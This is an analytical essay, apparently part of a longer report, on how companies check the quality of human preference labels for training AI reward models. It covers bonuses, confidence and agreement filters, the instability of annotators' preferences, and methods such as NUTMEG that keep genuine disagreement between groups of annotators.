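Suppose a company runs two projects with 1,000 labels each. In one, workers choose the more formal of two short emails. In the other, they choose which of two long programs is correct, when both pass a few simple tests. On both projects, workers judge 80% of pairs carefully and guess on the rest. A bonus gets them to judge every pair carefully, a bigger effect than most real bonuses have had.

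Careful workers choose the right email 95% of the time. We assume they choose the right program 54.3% of the time, like the students judging the trained model's programs in the study by Wen and colleagues. On each project, workers mark 200 labels as unsure. With emails, they recognise nearly three quarters of their guesses, so the labels they are sure of are 92% accurate and the ones they mark as unsure are 62% accurate. With programs, their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. The table uses the earlier signal measure, which combines the number of labels with their accuracy.

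| Treatment | Emails: accuracy | Emails: signal | Programs: accuracy | Programs: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 518 | 53.4% | 4.7 |
| Confidence filter | 92% | 564 | 53.4% | 3.8 |
| Bonus | 95% | 810 | 54.3% | 7.4 |

The bonus raises the signal by 56% on both projects, but 1,000 program labels are still worth only about as much as nine email labels. The filter helps slightly with the emails, but it discards a fifth of the program data without changing accuracy.

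Better tests would improve the labels for programs far more than a bonus would. If the tests let careful workers choose correctly 80% of the time, the signal would rise to 230 without any bonus. A bonus can even lower accuracy if the wrong program looks better. If careful workers choose the right program only 40% of the time, a bonus that stops workers from guessing reduces overall accuracy from 42% to 40%.

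### Matching the method to the cause

In the next table, "tested" means an experiment bears on the question, even if it used a different task or artificial noise. "Argued" means the case rests on reasoning or a mathematical model.

| Method | Lack of effort | Lack of knowledge | No single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | Argued: weak, because careless workers can claim to be sure | Tested: confidence is useful on some factual questions | Argued: removes close pairs |
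| Bonus | Tested: can help if it is large enough | Tested: little or no gain | Argued: rewards guessing the company's view |
| Repeated items | Argued: detects random clicking | Argued: misses steady mistakes | Tested: can reveal stable tastes |
| Majority vote | Argued: cancels out random clicks | Tested: helps unless most workers share the mistake | Argued: hides the minority |
| Model filter | Tested: dropping close pairs doesn't remove random errors | Tested: little gain without human-checked examples | Argued: removes less popular preferences |
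| Tools or experts | Unknown | Tested: search tools and evidence can help a lot | Argued: an expert's taste may not match the user's |

Some of the tested cells have little evidence behind them. For example, Beck and colleagues found no gain from a bonus on a task that required specialist rules, but their bonus was also very small. The evidence for tools comes mainly from DeepMind's fact-checking study and the Skywork project, and is stronger for search tools than for experts.

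A company that doesn't know the main cause of its workers' disagreements can take 100 pairs on which they disagreed and give the same people more time and search tools. If they now agree, they were probably missing information the first time, though the company may want to check a few answers in case they all found the same bad source. If they still disagree, the company can show them the pairs again a few weeks later. Workers who repeat their own choices but still differ from each other probably have different preferences, which higher pay or more evidence is unlikely to change.

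## When filtering removes real disagreement

Careful workers can disagree because they want different things, and a filter that compares each worker with the others can remove some of them as if they were careless. Suppose all the workers read carefully, but 80% prefer the shorter answer in every pair and 20% prefer the longer one. Someone in the larger group agrees with a random colleague 80% of the time, and someone in the smaller group only 20% of the time. A worker who chose answers by flipping a coin would agree 50% of the time, so a developer who dropped the workers with the lowest agreement would remove the whole minority before removing the coin-flipper.

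Real groups agree on most pairs, which makes the problem milder. With these proportions, the minority scores below someone who labels at random only if the two groups disagree on more than about 63% of pairs. But its members will still score lower than equally careful annotators in the majority, so a strict enough filter will remove them. Majority votes and bonuses for matching the majority also treat dissent as error.

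### Whom agreement filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified careless workers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who judged the safety of 350 items were careless. In the other, 40 of the 207 Mechanical Turk workers who answered 16 questions about their experience of the work were careless.

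The team ranked workers by three different scores and, for each one, removed workers starting with the lowest. The first score was each worker's average kappa with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid-Skene method and estimates how often each worker gives the correct answer instead of following a careless habit.

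On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter separated careless from genuine workers more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing a careless worker improves this accuracy as much as removing a genuine one reduces it, so at least half of the people removed at any cut-off were genuine. On the safety data, kappa and MACE were more accurate than keeping everyone only while they removed fewer than 10% of workers, and did best at 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone. All the filters moved the average label away from the genuine workers' average once they had removed more than about 5% of workers.

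The filters were built on the assumption that careless workers answer randomly, but most of the real ones had answer patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which often matches the majority. When the researchers added artificial workers who always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to catch them, although all three filters detected random clicking well.

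These results come from only two datasets, neither of which contains preference labels, and some workers may have been wrongly classed as careless. Still, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose makers had used this kind of filter, excluding people whose labels were inconsistent with their colleagues'.

No one seems to have published a count of which social groups lose the most workers to agreement filters, and Fleisig and colleagues don't break down their results this way. Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that gender and race significantly affected people's labels in four datasets on toxic language and hate speech. It also points out that sometimes only members of the targeted group will recognise a coded insult. An agreement filter would count their labels in such cases as mistakes.

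The evidence is more direct for filters that remove content than for filters that remove workers. A dataset curator quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that quality filters had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reports that an automatic filter disproportionately excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women. Neither finding shows what happens when a company filters its workers.

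### Whether there is a preference to keep

Disagreement is only worth keeping if the labels reflect preferences that annotators actually hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have worked hard on combining preferences without first checking that people have them. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

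One classification divides annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose an answer. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from a misunderstood task or a lapse of attention. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

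The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from varied backgrounds scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Cases | One person's scores for the same answer | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
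| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that just repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen workers |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but the researchers selected them for their large differences, so they can't be used to estimate how often. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They called all 18 reversals on greetings and similar exchanges non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about them. But the two ratings in each case only had to share the same prompt, answer and model, so the earlier conversation could differ. A person who thanked the AI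 for its advice and scored "You're welcome!" at 100 one time and 50 another may have been scoring the advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to similar prompts and counted a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict. The median worker conflicted on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The overall PRISM rate is less clear. They report 20% in their main results and 55% in a later check with the same thresholds, and they don't explain the difference.

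The PluriHarms figure counts some sensible ratings as conflicts. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests. An AI model had written eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the team kept at most two, so similar requests could differ in harm by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven similar pairs in this dataset and judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. In 106 of the 240 conflicts, the person had rated the more harmful request higher, as the researchers expected. Not counting these 106 as conflicts reduces the overall conflict rate from 36% to 20%.

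The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers considered the requests in each pair equivalent. People's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other. But people on average rated the two reactor requests 80 and 65, so many may have seen a real difference between them.

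Neither dataset contained preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and expect more trouble with questions about values. The 68% match rate in the three-day repeat test suggests that choices between two answers can be unstable too.

### What happens when inconsistent workers are removed

The paper claims that removing inconsistent workers from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of workers also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. If this held generally, a developer who filtered for consistency would train a stricter assistant.

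The figures of nearly 19% and 13 points both overstate the effect of the filter. According to the paper's appendix, using only the consistent workers flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. The 19% figure also includes the 11 verdicts that flipped when only the inconsistent workers were used. The 13 points are the gap between two equal halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only six or seven points.

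Li and colleagues had also chosen many borderline requests, whose verdicts flip easily. The simulated panels had only five people each, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if half of the workers were removed at random.

A bigger problem is that this part of the study measured inconsistency across different requests, rather than repeated items or even similar pairs. It compared the spread of each person's scores on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random sets of the same person's scores. Someone who gives 20 to a mild privacy request and 90 to a serious one therefore looks inconsistent, but may be judging more carefully than someone who looks consistent because they rate every privacy request 80.

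The consistent workers may hold stricter views about whole topics, in which case dropping the less consistent workers would remove more lenient or more finely graded opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Checking the workforce's demographics wouldn't reveal the loss either. Age, gender, race, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 workers. A developer could therefore remove many of the lenient workers and keep nearly the same demographic mix.

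Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases sensibly, and because it varies with wording and content. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had excluded the eight people out of 108 who failed any of three attention checks. The rest gave clearly harmful requests an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones 7. These results rule out widespread random clicking, but not occasional lapses. If each check accepts about a fifth of the scale, someone who rates one item in five at random still passes all three about 60% of the time.

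Another objection is that a better statistical model could correct for the noise, for example by estimating separate error rates for each worker. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four kinds of response need different remedies, and that the errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. The first answer is stronger, since no model can recover a preference that someone never had. Consistent leniency is easier to handle, because a model can estimate how strict each worker is.

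They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. As a cheap first step, they suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per worker. Judging one worker takes about 110 repeats, even under favourable assumptions, so such a small check is better suited to finding items on which many workers change their answers than to deciding whom to dismiss.

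Consistency checks also miss differences in how workers understand the question. One worker may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can repeat their choices perfectly. Removing either worker would only hide the ambiguity, so the remedy is to clarify the question.

### What the label is for

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on why the developer is collecting labels. In Coyne's account, a label can stand in for the developer's judgement, provide evidence, or act as a vote. Evidence can be about an independent fact or about what a community thinks, and the two kinds need different checks. The next table applies this argument to the main quality control methods.

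| Role of the label | Test against the developer's answers | Agreement between workers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the developer | Suitable | Suitable | Usually suitable |
| Evidence about a fact | Suitable if the answers are independently verified | Suitable, though people can share a mistake | Usually suitable |
| Evidence about a community's views | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, because the split is the finding |
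| Vote | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Possible, but needs a moral justification |

A label can be evidence about a fact, such as a medication dose, or about a community's standards, such as whether song lyrics are offensive. Coyne would let a company decide whether its assistant sounds excited or neutral, so workers can stand in for the company on questions of tone. Coyne thinks the public should have a vote on whether an assistant takes a stance on a politically controversial question.

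Coyne argues that one worker has no authority over anyone else, but a random or representative group might, if the company agrees to accept the result of its vote. Whoever happens to sign up on Mechanical Turk wouldn't be such a group. A company that accepted the result could still check that voters had read the question.

If a company wants to learn community standards but dismisses workers who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn its staff's standards. It may also appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping control. OpenAI avoided this problem with InstructGPT by stating openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, which was consistent with selecting workers who agreed with them.

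Vague instructions can mix the roles too. A worker told to choose the more harmless answer may not know whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why agreement is often low. The proposed solution is to collect separate labels for separate qualities, with different workers and checks for each. This would cost more, and the company would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

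### Training on the split

If the split matters, the developer can train the reward model on the share of workers who chose each answer. Let s be the share who chose A and P the Bradley-Terry probability of A. The penalty becomes

penalty = −[s × ln P + (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)]

The training penalty is lowest when P, the model's predicted probability that a worker prefers response A, equals s, the share of workers who chose A. If 70% of workers choose A, the best gap between the two responses' scores is 0.85. A majority vote replaces the 70% with 100%, so the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the scores further apart. Training on every individual label gives the same result as training on the share.

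Researchers have also begun to test models against the split in annotators' labels instead of a single correct label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that score a model by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. If a model predicts 90–10 and annotators split 70–30, the error is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4.

Filtering is useful because careless labels can make a small minority look much larger. If 5% of people prefer B but a fifth of all labels are random clicks, B gets 14% of the labels, and 10 of those points come from the random clicks. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also looking at completion times and unambiguous test questions, which can identify careless workers without penalising unusual opinions.

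*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method meant to remove careless labels while keeping disagreement between groups. The method resembles MACE, but it allows each group of workers to have its own correct answer. Workers can therefore disagree with the majority without looking careless, as long as they usually give their own group's answer.

One test of NUTMEG used simulated workers, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, the usual methods got worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each worker was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

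Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. In another simulation, where the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the minority made up 30% of workers, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's answers with five labels per item. Assuming that the minority always agreed with the majority would have recovered 80%. When the minority made up 10% of workers, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item. Developers who collect one to five labels per pair would need to recruit more people from small groups or pool labels across many prompts.

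Ivey and colleagues also trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, then compared the predictions with ratings from new people. For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's group labels came closest to each group's actual split, ahead of models trained on majority votes and on the raw labels. This result supports removing noise while keeping group differences. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers think people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to the groups, such as whether they minded swearing in an encouraging message.

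Grouping workers by demographics may be too crude to capture many differences in preference. In PluriHarms, workers' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Demographic grouping also requires personal data about workers. Developers could instead group workers by how they label, but Ivey and colleagues didn't test this.

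Another option is to model each person. Li and colleagues gave 100 of one PluriHarms worker's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that worker's ratings of 50 other requests. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when given the group's average ratings instead. This is also evidence against treating most of the disagreement as noise, since past ratings wouldn't help predict the ratings of someone who rated at random. Some of the gain may come only from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores.

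If 70% of people prefer A, ordinary training pushes the assistant towards A for everyone, even when the reward model captures the split correctly. To serve the minority, the developer has to keep separate scores for groups or individuals, or have the assistant ask users what they want.
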